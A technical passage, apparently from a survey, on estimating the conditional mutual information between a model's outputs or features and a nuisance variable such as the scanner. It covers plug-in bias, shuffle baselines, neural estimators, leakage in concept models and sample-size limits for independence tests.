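In the chest X-ray experiment, the label was fluid around the lungs and the nuisance was the patient's sex. Oversampling raised the area under the ROC curve on the reversed test from 45.8% to 79.8%. It also made sex harder to predict from the disease features, with accuracy falling from 76.5% to 64.0%. So behaviour sometimes improves because the features lose information about the nuisance, and sometimes because the last layer stops using that information. Measuring the output cannot distinguish the two.

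### Encoding and use

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) draws a similar distinction in research on the inner workings of neural networks. It defines three properties. A representation encodes a variable if the mutual information between them exceeds a chosen positive threshold. The variable is decodable if some member of a specified family of readouts, such as linear classifiers, can recover it accurately enough. The model uses the variable if an intervention on it changes the distribution of the model's predictions. The paper proves that encoding does not imply decodability and that decodability does not imply use. Predictor A is an example of the second result, because the scanner number is decodable from its two features but its output does not depend on that number.

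*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) both define encoding without conditioning on the task. The latter counts a model as encoding group membership if a classifier can recover the group from its features better than chance. By that standard, even a version of A with no scanner feature encodes the scanner, because its features carry information about the label, which is associated with the scanner. Conditioning on T removes that association, but I(F; N | T) still measures whether the features encode the scanner, not whether the model uses that information.

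*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that a readout's dependence on a nuisance can change greatly while the information about the nuisance in the representation stays the same. It generates vectors with 256 coordinates by adding a task variable along one direction, a nuisance along another, and random noise. Adding or subtracting the nuisance direction changes the nuisance in a vector, so its effect on a readout is easy to measure. When the two directions did not overlap and the nuisance was unrelated to the task in the training data, the readouts hardly responded to this change. When the nuisance agreed with the task variable in 90% of training cases, the paper's sensitivity score rose to about 0.75. The test vectors came from the same process both times, so I(F; N | T) was the same and only the learned readout differed.

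Trained models show similar gaps between what their representations encode and what their outputs depend on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and recommends removing or changing the encoded information to see whether later computations change. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reports that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this does not always lead to unfair predictions.

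### Leakage in concept models

The most detailed measurements of this kind come from concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the species from its representations of those concepts. It is meant to let a person see why the model chose a species and correct any concept it got wrong. Leakage occurs when the representation of a concept also carries other information.

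Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training makes leakage likely because it only requires each part of the representation to predict its concept, and a part that contained the entire image could do that too. To measure leakage, they estimate I(N; Z | C), where C is the concepts, Z is the representation and N is a property of the image outside the list of concepts. They train one classifier to predict N from the concepts alone and another to predict it from the concepts and the representation, then report the difference in remaining uncertainty about N as a percentage of H(N).

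The experiments covered five datasets and several kinds of model. The table shows the average leakage for task-related properties, with task accuracy in brackets. The paper's own "minimal" model adds a penalty for information beyond the concepts, and its row gives the results at the strongest setting.

| Model | MPI3D (objects) | Shapes3D (shapes) | CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | CUB (birds) | AwA2 (animals) |
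|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% (100%) | 45.5% (100%) | 19.8% (72.1%) | 3.8% (77.4%) | 1.5% (91.6%) |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% (99.9%) | 18.1% (100%) | 18.5% (73.8%) | 3.8% (77.6%) | 1.4% (91.1%) |
| Minimal | 0% (24.9%) | 0% (30.1%) | 17.6% (70.5%) | 2.4% (73.5%) | 0.7% (88.7%) |

An ordinary concept bottleneck removed much of the extra information on Shapes3D but little or none on the three sets of natural images. The penalty removed all of the extra information on the two artificial datasets, but it also removed most of the accuracy.

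Almudévar and colleagues also measured properties unrelated to the task. On Shapes3D, the representation of the model without concepts reduced the uncertainty about orientation, which does not help identify the shape, by 42.7% of H(N). This model named every shape correctly, and for a perfect predictor I(decision; N | Y) is zero. Its features therefore contained a large amount of information about orientation, although its decisions contained none given Y. The minimal model removed this information at every setting of the penalty.

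They argue that the lost accuracy should not count against their model, because it indicates that the predictions rely less on nuisances. But they class everything missing from the concept list as a nuisance, including properties needed for the right answer, so in the terms used here their T is incomplete.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses this objection to defend some leakage. If the concepts for identifying reptiles omit scales, a model can be accurate only if information about scales reaches its answer by another route. The paper proposes that leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the representation to contain all the label information that the image provides and the concepts lack. Localization requires the information about each concept to be in the part of the representation that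 changes when a person corrects that concept.

His main example uses bird photos labelled with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified the species 47.6% of the time. A second model had 500 additional features and a training term that penalized errors made after every concept had been set to its true value. The second model identified the species 73.3% of the time, predicted the concepts almost equally well, and improved more when people corrected them. The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. On average, they shared 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.45 for two training runs of the model without leakage.

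This is good evidence that leakage does not necessarily spoil a model, but it does not show that leaked nuisances are harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga still considers the danger of shortcuts a legitimate concern. He also points out that no property of the representation alone can guarantee that corrections will help, because that also depends on the label predictor.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved a stronger result (2026). Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision, replacing a wrong concept with the right one can increase the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. The correction changes only one part of the representation, and the label predictor may predict poorly from the new combination. In their experiments,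 the training term from the earlier paper reduced the harm when people corrected every concept, but not reliably when they corrected only some. Knowing in detail what a representation contains may therefore not be enough to predict the effect of changing it.

### A bound that needs no record of the nuisance

Computing I(F; N | T) requires a record of the nuisance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, derive an upper bound that does not:

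I(Z; N | C) ≤ I(Z; X | C).

Here Z is the representation, X is the whole input and C is the label or a coarser grouping of labels. The bound assumes that, given C, the nuisance can affect the representation only through the input. This holds for a network that receives only the X-ray, but not for one that also receives the scanner number from the hospital's records, unless X includes that number.

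The chain rule shows why the bound holds and how loose it can be. Under the assumption, the nuisance adds nothing about Z once X and C are known, so

I(Z; X | C) = I(Z; N | C) + I(Z; X | N, C).

The last term measures everything else the representation retains about the image, including legitimate detail such as the severity of the disease. If A's only feature were the sign and B's only feature were the scanner number, I(Z; X | C) would be 0.469 bits for both, although I(Z; N | C) is zero for A. A low value of the bound therefore shows that the representation contains little nuisance information, but a high value does not show that it contains any. I(Z; X | C) is also usually infinite if a network computes continuous features without randomness. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to the representation.

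They use the bound mainly to justify a training penalty. This penalty, combined with a second one on the total information about the input, raised balanced accuracy on blood cell images from 63.5% to 72.2% when only 1% of the training data was available. The result supports using the penalty to learn from little data, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how much of the gain came from removing nuisances.

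### Low values from a collapsed representation

A representation that is the same for every image scores zero, like the constant predictor. Zhang and colleagues use this case to show that a penalty on I(Z; X | C) alone does not control the total information in a representation. The case is also a reason not to take a low I(F; N | T) as a sign of quality.

Partial collapse is harder to notice. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, simulated a particle moving in a box and trained networks on 12 noisy measurements of it. The nuisance was which of four kinds of sensor distortion affected the measurements, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A classifier identified the distortion 99% of the time from the features of a network trained only to predict future measurements. The figure fell to 51% for a network trained only to make its successive representations predictable,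 but a linear readout of that network's features explained only 9% of the variance in the particle's true position and velocity, compared with 63% for the first network. One network trained on a combination of objectives did well on both counts, with 27% for the distortion and 85% for the particle's state. Quellec therefore recommends reading the two figures together.

The simulation also shows why conditioning matters for representations. For another of the networks, the classifier identified the distortion 31% of the time from the features alone, which is close to guessing, and 76% of the time when it also received the particle's true state. The true state helps because a shift in a position reading cannot be detected without knowing the true position. A test of the features alone would therefore have missed most of the dependence that I(F; N | T) measures.

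### Which question each location answers

If a hospital acts only on yes-or-no flags at a fixed threshold, I(decision; N | T) is the relevant measure. The score matters if the threshold might change, if doctors see the probability, or if the score determines which patients are seen first. Suppose a version of A gives 0.90 to images with the sign and 0.10 to the rest, and adds 0.05 if the image came from scanner 1. At a threshold of 0.5 it makes the same decisions as A, so I(decision; N | T) is zero. But its score identifies the scanner exactly, so I(score; N | T) is 0.469 bits, and if the hospital raised the threshold to 0.92, only images from scanner 1 could be flagged. The score also matters for reward models, because the language model trains on the reward itself. A small bonus for length can influence training even if it never changes which of two test answers the reward model scores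 higher.

I(F; N | T) limits how much any last layer built on the features F could reveal about the nuisance, so it suits a network whose features others will reuse. For a model already in use, comparing the values for F and the score is often more informative than either value alone. If the value is high for F but low for the score, the last layer is removing nuisance information that the features contain, so the output needs a new test whenever someone retunes that layer.

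## How is the quantity estimated from a finite sample?

The counts for the two scanners were idealized so that every proportion equaled its expected value. In a real test set the proportions vary by chance, so any value of I(Ŷ; N | T) computed from them is an estimate, and many estimators are biased in a predictable direction.

### Counting categories

If the output, the nuisance and the task variables are all categories, the simplest method is to put the sample's fractions into the definition in place of the probabilities. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate. With T = Y, it is the average over all cases of

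log₂ [ c(Ŷ, N, Y) · c(Y) / ( c(Ŷ, Y) · c(N, Y) ) ],

where c counts the cases that match the current one on the variables in brackets. Take predictor B and a diseased patient from scanner 0. There are 100 cases with the same output, scanner and label, 1,000 with the same label, 100 with the same output and label, and 100 with the same scanner and label. The ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 3.32 bits. For a diseased patient from scanner 1 the logarithm is only 0.152 bits, but there are nine times as many of them, and the average is 0.469 bits, as before.

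For predictor A, the idealized counts give exactly zero, but a real sample almost never would. A might flag 86 of the 100 diseased patients from scanner 0 and 811 of the 900 from scanner 1, and that difference counts as dependence in the formula. A chance difference in the opposite direction would also raise the estimate. These errors can't cancel, because the plug-in estimate is an average of divergences, which are never negative.

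The size of this bias is known. According to Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, if output and nuisance are conditionally independent, then 2n times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where n is the number of cases. Its degrees of freedom are |Y|(|Ŷ| − 1)(|N| − 1), where |Y| is the number of different labels, and so on. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the average estimate is about

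|Y|(|Ŷ| − 1)(|N| − 1) / (2n) nats.

Suppose a classifier with 2 outputs and 2 labels receives images from 10 hospitals, and the test set has 500 cases. The estimate then has 2 × 1 × 9 = 18 degrees of freedom. If the classifier's output is independent of the hospital given the label, the estimate will still average 18/1,000 = 0.018 nats, or 0.026 bits, and in nine samples out of ten it will fall between about 0.014 and 0.042 bits. An estimate of 0.03 bits from such a test set is therefore probably noise rather than a sign of a small dependence.

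This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When there is real dependence, the random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so in a large sample the random error is larger than the bias. The bias can also be negative, as it is for B. B's output identifies the scanner, so its plug-in estimate is the estimated entropy of the scanner given the label, and plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average.

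The formula needs many cases for each value of the task variables. If T includes age, severity and a dozen findings, most combinations may occur only once. A case alone in its group contributes log₂ 1 = 0, so if every case were alone, the estimate would be zero for any predictor, including B. Mielniczuk describes this problem in feature selection, where methods based on this estimate soon stopped detecting real dependence because the data had been divided too thinly.

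### Subtracting a shuffled baseline

The bias formula is an approximation, and it is poor when some groups are small. A more direct way to find the bias is to destroy the dependence and see what the estimator returns:

1. Among the cases with the same label, shuffle the nuisance values at random, leaving outputs and labels where they are.
2. Compute the plug-in estimate on the shuffled data.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and average the results.
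4. Subtract the average from the original estimate.

Shuffling within labels keeps the number of images from each scanner the same for each label, so it preserves the association between scanner and label. It removes only the association between scanner and output that remains once the label is fixed. In the example with 10 hospitals, the shuffled average would be about 0.026 bits, and subtracting it would reduce an estimate of 0.03 bits to 0.004.

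The corrected figure can be negative, and rounding negative results up to zero puts back some of the upward bias. The baseline is also correct only when there is no dependence, so for B it subtracts an upward bias that B's estimate doesn't have. With 2,000 images and two scanners, the baseline is about 0.0007 bits, so the error is harmless, but it could matter with many hospitals and few cases.

Shuffling fails when T is continuous because no two cases have exactly the same value of T. Mielniczuk describes a substitute that gives each case the nuisance value of another case with a similar value of T. Because the match is only approximate, this removes some of the association between T and the nuisance as well as the predictor's conditional dependence on the nuisance.

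### Correcting a fitted model

When T has too many values to count, an analyst can fit a model that predicts the output and the nuisance jointly from T, then compute the measure from the model's probabilities. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, compare two ways to correct the result. They study the association between an outcome and a protected group given a person's other features, but the same mathematics applies when the outcome is a classifier's yes-or-no output and the features are the task variables.

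Both corrections use the influence function, which describes how much a small change in the distribution would change the quantity of interest. The one-step correction adds its average over cases that the model was not fitted to. For conditional mutual information, everything then simplifies to an average over those held-out cases of

log [ p̂(ŷ, n | t) / ( p̂(ŷ | t) p̂(n | t) ) ],

where p̂ is the model's probability and n is, in this formula only, the case's nuisance value.

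This average can be negative, although the true quantity can't. Suppose output and nuisance are independent and behave like fair coins, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25 and the true quantity is zero. By chance, the fitted model assigns 0.3 to each of the two combinations in which they agree and 0.2 to each of the others. The logarithm is 0.263 bits when they agree and −0.322 when they differ. The uncorrected estimate weights these by the model's own probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, and comes to 0.029 bits. In the held-out cases, output and nuisance agree only half the time, so the one-step estimate is about 0.5 × 0.263 − 0.5 × 0.322 = −0.029 bits. The correction has replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size.

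The second correction, targeted estimation, adjusts the fitted probabilities instead of the total. It uses the held-out cases to adjust them until the average correction is close to zero, then computes the measure from the adjusted probabilities. In the coin example, this would move 0.3 and 0.2 back towards 0.25. The result is again an average of divergences, so it can't be negative.

Rudoler and colleagues tested the one-step and targeted estimators in simulations where the true value was zero. With 30 features and 5,000 cases, the one-step estimate averaged −0.0186 nats and the targeted estimate averaged 0.0006. In a different design with 10,000 cases, the averages were −0.0097 and 0.0001. An error of 0.0186 nats is large compared with values found in real data. In census records of 49,531 people, the targeted method estimated the association between sex and an income above $50,000, given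 11 other characteristics, at 0.0008 nats. Targeting improves the estimate, but Rudoler and colleagues point out that the usual confidence interval is still unjustified when the true value is zero.

### Predicting the nuisance

Another method needs only ordinary classifiers. It uses the identity I(Ŷ; N | T) = H(N | T) − H(N | Ŷ, T) and estimates each entropy by how well a classifier can predict the nuisance:

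1. Split the data into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train one classifier to predict the nuisance from the task variables.
3. Train a second one to predict it from the task variables and the output.
4. On the held-out part, compute the log loss of each. This is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the nuisance value that actually occurred.
5. Subtract the second log loss from the first.

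On the X-rays, a classifier that sees only the label does best when it assigns 90% probability to the more likely scanner, for a log loss of 0.469 bits. A's output doesn't help, so the second log loss is also 0.469 and the difference is zero. B's output reveals the scanner, so the second log loss can fall to zero and the difference is 0.469. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage in concept models this way.

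Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, a method for training classifiers that are fair and resist corrupted data, proved a formula that shows which way this method errs:

I(N; Ŷ | Y) = max over D of E[ log D(N | Ŷ, Y) ] + H(N | Y).

Here D is any rule that takes an output and a label and assigns a probability to each value of the nuisance, and E is the average over the whole population. The best D is the true conditional distribution. Any other D has a higher log loss, and the excess is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the one D predicts. A weak classifier therefore underestimates the measure. If the second classifier always gave the right scanner a probability of only 95% from B's output, its log loss would be 0.074 bits and the estimate would be 0.395 bits instead of 0.469.

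The estimate can miss all of the dependence. The earlier score (0.6 for scanner 0, 0.3 or 0.9 for scanner 1) reveals the scanner without being correlated with it. A logistic regression on that score would give an estimate of zero, although a small decision tree would identify the scanner every time. The problem is more serious in training, because minimizing a lower bound does not guarantee that the true quantity is small. Roh and colleagues train their classifier against a second, single-layer network that predicts the protected attribute. The classifier may have learned only to encode the attribute in a form that such a simple network cannot detect.

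The estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the first term, H(N | T), is also accurate. If T is just the label, counting gives an accurate estimate of this term. If T is complicated, the first classifier may be weak too, and its log loss will be too high, which raises the estimate. Suppose severity predicts the scanner, T contains a long list of findings that together determine severity, and the output is a correct severity score. The first classifier may not learn to compute severity from the findings, while the second receives it directly as the score. The difference is then positive even though the output and the scanner are conditionally independent given T. A good check is to train the first classifier several times with increasing capacity and see whether the difference shrinks.

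The one-step estimate is a special case of this method in which both classifiers come from one joint model, because its log ratio equals log p̂(n | ŷ, t) − log p̂(n | t). Estimates from separate classifiers can also fall below zero when there is no dependence, because the classifier that uses ŷ learns patterns in the training data that do not recur.

### Continuous scores

For a continuous score, the easiest approach is to sort the scores into bins and count. By the data-processing inequality, binning can only remove information, so with few bins the true value for the binned score may be well below that for the original. With many bins the plug-in bias returns. If the classifier at the 10 hospitals gave a score in 10 bins instead of a yes or no, the degrees of freedom would rise from 18 to 162, and the bias formula would give 0.162 nats with the same 500 cases. (With an average of 2.5 cases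 per cell, the formula is only a rough guide.)

Nearest-neighbour estimators let the data set the size of the bins. For each case, find its k-th nearest neighbour on output, nuisance and task variables together, and note the distance. Then count the cases within that distance when you compare only the output and the task variables, only the nuisance and the task variables, and only the task variables. The estimate is roughly the average of

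log₂ [ k · c(T) / ( c(Ŷ, T) · c(N, T) ) ],

which is the plug-in formula with neighbourhoods in place of categories. The actual estimators replace the logarithm with the digamma function, which is close to it for large counts and corrects for small ones.

Mielniczuk reports that nearest-neighbour methods work better than estimating smooth densities and putting them into the definition, which requires very large samples. But nearest-neighbour methods work less well when there are many dimensions. With one score, one nuisance variable and a few task variables, a case's nearest neighbours resemble it. If the output is a representation with 500 coordinates, even the nearest neighbour may be far away, and the estimator then averages over cases that have little in common.

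### Neural lower bounds

For representations, researchers often use the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, or MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a network f to give a high score to real pairs (x, z) and a low score to pairs made by matching each x with a z from a random case. It relies on an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any bounded f:

I(X; Z) ≥ E[ f(x, z) ] over real pairs − ln E[ e^f(x, z) ] over random pairs.

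The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of the ratio between the joint probability and the product of the separate probabilities. Training f to increase the right-hand side therefore brings that side closer to the mutual information.

The second average is the weak point because it averages an exponential. A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it, and a finite sample may contain none of them. The estimated right-hand side is then too high and may no longer be a lower bound. Belghazi and colleagues published a theorem that a moderate number of samples is enough, but McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found that its proof applied Hoeffding's inequality as if the scores were being averaged, rather than their exponentials. With the error corrected, the required sample size grows exponentially with the range of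 the scores.

Conditional mutual information adds a difficulty of its own. Seo and colleagues compute Cobias, their measure of bias in a network's features, as a difference:

I(F; N | Y) = I(F; (N, Y)) − I(F; Y).

They estimate each term on the right with MINE. Suppose the true values are 1.0 and 0.6, so the difference is 0.4. If the two networks reach 0.9 and 0.3, the estimated difference is 0.6, which is too high. If they reach 0.7 and 0.6, it is 0.1, and if they reach 0.5 and 0.6, it is negative. In all three cases, each network gives a valid lower bound on its own term, but the difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value, because a shortfall in the first term lowers it and a shortfall in the second raises it. Some of the Cobias scores in the paper are as low as 0.011, and two independently trained networks could easily differ by more than that.

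Seo and colleagues noticed that subtracting two estimators could make training unstable, so their training penalty uses I((F, Y); N) instead. This equals I(F; N | Y) + I(Y; N), and the last term does not change as the network learns. The same identity suggests a safer way to measure I(F; N | Y) when the label and nuisance are categories. An analyst can find I(Y; N) by counting and subtract it from a neural estimate of I((F, Y); N). Apart from the sampling problem just described, a weak estimating network can then only lower the result.

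### A limit that applies to every method

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit that no better estimator can remove. Suppose a method takes n independent pairs and returns a number that is at or below the true mutual information with at least 99% probability, whatever distribution the data come from. If n is at least 50, then on data from any distribution that number will be no more than

2 ln n + 5 nats

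with at least 96% probability.

The proof uses the birthday problem. If a variable has vastly more than n² equally likely values, a sample of n will probably contain no repeats. It then looks like a sample from a variable with only a few dozen times n² values, whose entropy is about 2 ln n nats plus a constant. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy for discrete variables, so a method that must be correct for the second variable cannot guarantee a larger value for the first. The limit also applies to conditional mutual information, since ordinary mutual information is the special case in which T never varies.

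The limit rarely matters for a classifier's output. With 2,000 cases it is 20.2 nats, or 29 bits, while a yes-or-no output has at most 1 bit of mutual information with any variable. The limit also doesn't matter for a representation F when the nuisance N is the scanner, because I(F; N | Y) cannot exceed 0.469 bits however many features F has. It matters when both variables carry a lot of information, such as a representation and the background of a photo, or a representation and the entire input, as in Zhang and colleagues' bound.

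Accurate estimates are still possible, because the theorem only rules out guarantees that hold for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos recommend fitting one model to X alone and another to X given Z, then subtracting the second model's log loss from the first's. This is a more general form of the classifier method. They used 128-dimensional Gaussian data to compare this difference of entropies with neural lower bounds. One of those bounds, InfoNCE, trains a network to pick the true partner of x from a batch of candidates. Its value can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which was 4.85 nats in this comparison.

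| True value (nats) | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These results are best cases, because every method's settings were tuned to the known answer. On pairs of related news articles, where the true value is unknown, the paper's method gave 120 bits. Certifying 120 bits without assumptions would take about 10¹⁷ pairs. On randomly matched articles, where the true value is zero, the method gave −2.38 bits. This error is small compared with 120 bits but five times as large as B's entire dependence on the scanner.

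### High-dimensional features

The number of cases needed to make an estimate for a representation depends less on the number of features than on how many independent directions carry the dependence. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports tests of neural estimators on synthetic pairs of 500-coordinate vectors that shared 4 bits of information. When the 4 bits came from 10 hidden variables, the estimators recovered about 4 bits from 256 pairs. When the 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden variables, the estimators found only part of them, even with about 100,000 pairs. With 500 hidden variables, each carried 0.008 bits and the estimates stayed far too low.

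The procedure was also tested on pairs of handwritten digit images that shared only the identity of the digit, so their true mutual information was log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With 16,384 pairs, it gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. On noisy colour photos, the estimates settled quickly when they used features from a network already trained on such photos, but were still rising at around 100,000 pairs when the estimator had to learn from the pixels. This is encouraging for measuring I(F; N | T) in a trained model, because its features may already have separated out the relevant directions.

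Abdelaleem and colleagues' most useful contribution may be a way to detect when the estimate fails. They divide the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the mutual information in each part. If the average estimate changes linearly as the parts get smaller, they extend the line back to estimate the result for unlimited data. If it curves, the method has failed, and they recommend reporting the failure instead of a number.

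*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour methods, neural lower bounds and generative methods, which learn a model of the data. No type performed best in every setting. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods beat neural lower bounds and used less time and memory. Generative methods handled high mutual information and many dimensions best, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

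The errors were often large. The true values for the continuous data ranged from 0 to 10, and on pairs of single variables, MINE's average error was between 1.36 and 1.51 even with 10,000 samples. InfoNCE's average error fell from about 3 with 100 samples to about 1.1 with 10,000, with most of the improvement in the first 1,000. Much of the remaining error comes from true values too high for any classifier's output to reach. When the true value was low, Foresti and colleagues found that neural lower bounds remained accurate with as few as 500 samples.

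One of their tests pairs a continuous variable with a version of itself rounded into categories, much as a continuous score might reveal a categorical nuisance. The standard nearest-neighbour method had an average error of at least 2.2 at every setting of k. Another method, WKL, was off by at least 4.8, only slightly better than estimating zero every time. For a score and a scanner, the classifier method is therefore safer, as is a nearest-neighbour method built for mixed data, such as the one with k = 7 that Rudoler and colleagues used for comparison.

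Generative methods do well on standard tests if they have enough data. *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to remove noise from one variable, both with and without the other variable as a hint. Each condition gives a curve of the network's error as the amount of noise varies, and the mutual information is half the area between the two curves. The best version succeeded on 39 of the 40 tasks in a common benchmark, compared with 35 for an earlier method of this type, but it trained on 100,000 samples per task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between two learned errors is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information and can be negative. One of their variants avoids negative results by averaging the squared distance between the network's reconstructions with and without the hint.

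All of these benchmarks concern ordinary mutual information. A conditional value calculated by subtracting two such estimates is subject to the errors in both.

### When the true value is infinite

If output and nuisance are both continuous and the output copies the nuisance exactly, their mutual information is infinite. To show why, McAllester and Stratos describe the mutual information of continuous variables as the highest value that any binning can produce. For example, if a model's score equals the brightness of the X-ray and we sort both into m equally common bins, the two bin numbers always agree, so they share log₂ m bits. This is 3.3 bits for 10 bins and 10 bits for 1,024, and it grows without limit as m increases.

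For jointly Gaussian variables, Mielniczuk gives the conditional mutual information as −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the partial correlation between output and nuisance given the task variables. This is 1.20 bits for ρ = 0.9, 2.83 bits for ρ = 0.99 and 4.48 bits for ρ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Even a weak effect can make the measure infinite. Suppose a score is a function of the task variables T plus 0.001 times the brightness. Once T is fixed, the score determines the brightness exactly, so the measure is infinite, as it would be with a coefficient of 1,000. The measure is finite only if the output also varies for other reasons, such as image details not included in T.

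Estimators still return a finite number in these cases. If the score is an exact copy of the brightness and T is constant, the nearest-neighbour formula gives about log₂(n / k). With k = 3, this is 8.4 bits for 1,000 cases and 11.7 bits for 10,000, so the estimate depends on the sample size and not on the model. An estimate that keeps rising as data are added is a warning sign of such a case.

One remedy is to round the score to the precision its users act on, such as whole percentage points. Another is to add random noise of a stated size. Both make the true value finite, but it then depends on the rounding or noise, so two models should be compared using the same rounding or noise for both. A discrete nuisance avoids the problem because the measure cannot exceed H(N | T), however precise the score is.

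### What to report

A number of bits means little without the following details:

- the definitions of N and T, and whether the output is a decision, a score or a representation, with any rounding or noise
- the unit
- the number of cases, and the size of the smallest group with the same nuisance value and task variables
- the estimator and its settings, including which cases were held out and how well each classifier predicted the nuisance
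- the average and spread of the estimates after shuffling the nuisance within each value of T, and whether the reported figure has this baseline subtracted
- the ceiling H(N | T), if the nuisance is discrete
- an interval, or a statement that the usual one does not apply because the estimate is close to zero
- for neural estimates, the result on smaller parts of the data and on data with a known answer

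The last item is worth reporting for other estimators too. An analyst can replace the output with a copy of the nuisance in a chosen fraction of cases, calculate what the measure should then be, and check that the estimate matches.

For predictor B, the report could read: "I(decision; scanner | label) = 0.469 bits (95% interval 0.43 to 0.51). This is a plug-in estimate from 2,000 images, with at least 100 for each combination of scanner and label. The average after shuffling within labels was 0.0007 bits, which was not subtracted. The estimated ceiling is 0.469 bits." The interval extends past the ceiling because the ceiling is also an estimate, and the share of patients from each scanner would differ slightly in another sample.

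## Can a finite test set show that the dependence is absent?

Someone who says that a predictor shows no dependence on the scanner may mean any of three things:

- The estimate of I(Ŷ; N | T) is small.
- A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that output and scanner are conditionally independent.
- The true value is below a stated bound, with a stated level of confidence.

Only the bound supports a claim that the dependence is nearly absent. For example, suppose a predictor D outputs the scanner number for a random 10% of images and behaves like A for the rest. Among diseased patients, it flags 91% of those from scanner 1 and 81% of those from scanner 0. Among healthy patients, it flags 19% and 9%, respectively. Its I(Ŷ; N | Y) is 0.006 bits.

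Suppose the test set has only 200 images. The plug-in estimate is biased upwards, so it averages 0.007 bits for A, whose true value is zero. The estimate for D would often be that low too.

A test of independence can reuse the estimates from data shuffled within labels. Its p-value is the fraction of all estimates, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one, and the test rejects independence if this fraction is 0.05 or less. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, for any sample size and any statistic. If output and scanner are unrelated within each label, every shuffled arrangement was as likely to occur as the real one, so the real estimate has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%.

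This guarantee covers only false alarms. The test would miss D in roughly 80% of samples with 200 images and about 4% with 2,000. A predictor can therefore pass because it is independent of the scanner or because the test set is small, and an analyst can make a pass more likely by collecting less data.

The 95% upper bound is the amount of dependence above which an estimate as low as the observed one would occur in fewer than 5% of samples. If the estimate equals the average for A, the bound is about 0.028 bits with 200 images and 0.0028 bits with 2,000, so only the larger test set rules out D. These figures use a large-sample approximation, which is rough for 200 images because only 10 of them show diseased patients from scanner 0. Even if the true value were exactly zero, the predictor could still rely on the nuisance, because the nuisance can change individual outputs in ways that cancel.

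### How many cases a bound takes

Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, studied how many independent cases a test needs to distinguish a value of zero from a value of at least ε. They require the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3, which repeating the test can raise. If the true value is between zero and ε, they accept either answer. When ε is small, their result implies that a sufficient number of cases is

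max( k₁^(3/4) · k₂^(1/4) · k_T^(3/4), k₁^(1/4) · k₂^(1/4) · k_T^(7/8) ) / ε,

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Here k_T is the number of values that the task variables can take, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers for the output and the nuisance, with the larger one first.

Halving ε therefore doubles the number of cases needed, as in the scanner example, where ten times as many images gave a bound one tenth the size. Giving T 16 times as many values multiplies the number by 8 to about 11. The increase is less than proportional because the test does not require estimating the whole distribution. If all three variables have k values, the number of cases needed grows at least as fast as k³ for estimating the distribution, but as k^(7/4) for the test. Seyfried and colleagues conjecture that no test can do better, and have proved this for some combinations of sizes.

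Their method builds artificial cases in which output and nuisance are conditionally independent given T. It takes two real cases with the same value of T and combines the output of one with the nuisance of the other. Such a test is limited because, as with the plug-in estimate, a value of T that occurs only once contributes nothing.

If the number of cases is large enough and the test returns "independent", the analyst has grounds to say that the true value is below ε. But the test may return "dependent" for a predictor whose true value is far below ε and of no practical importance. Requiring the test to accept such predictors can greatly increase the number of cases it needs. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) calculates this increase for a simpler problem, checking whether a distribution over k values matches a known one. Distinguishing an exact match from a distance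 of k^(−1/10) takes about k^0.7 samples. If the test must also accept every distribution within a distance of k^(−1/5), the number rises to nearly k.

### When the task variable is continuous

If T is continuous, such as a severity score with many decimal places, shuffling within each value changes nothing, and the p-value is always 1.

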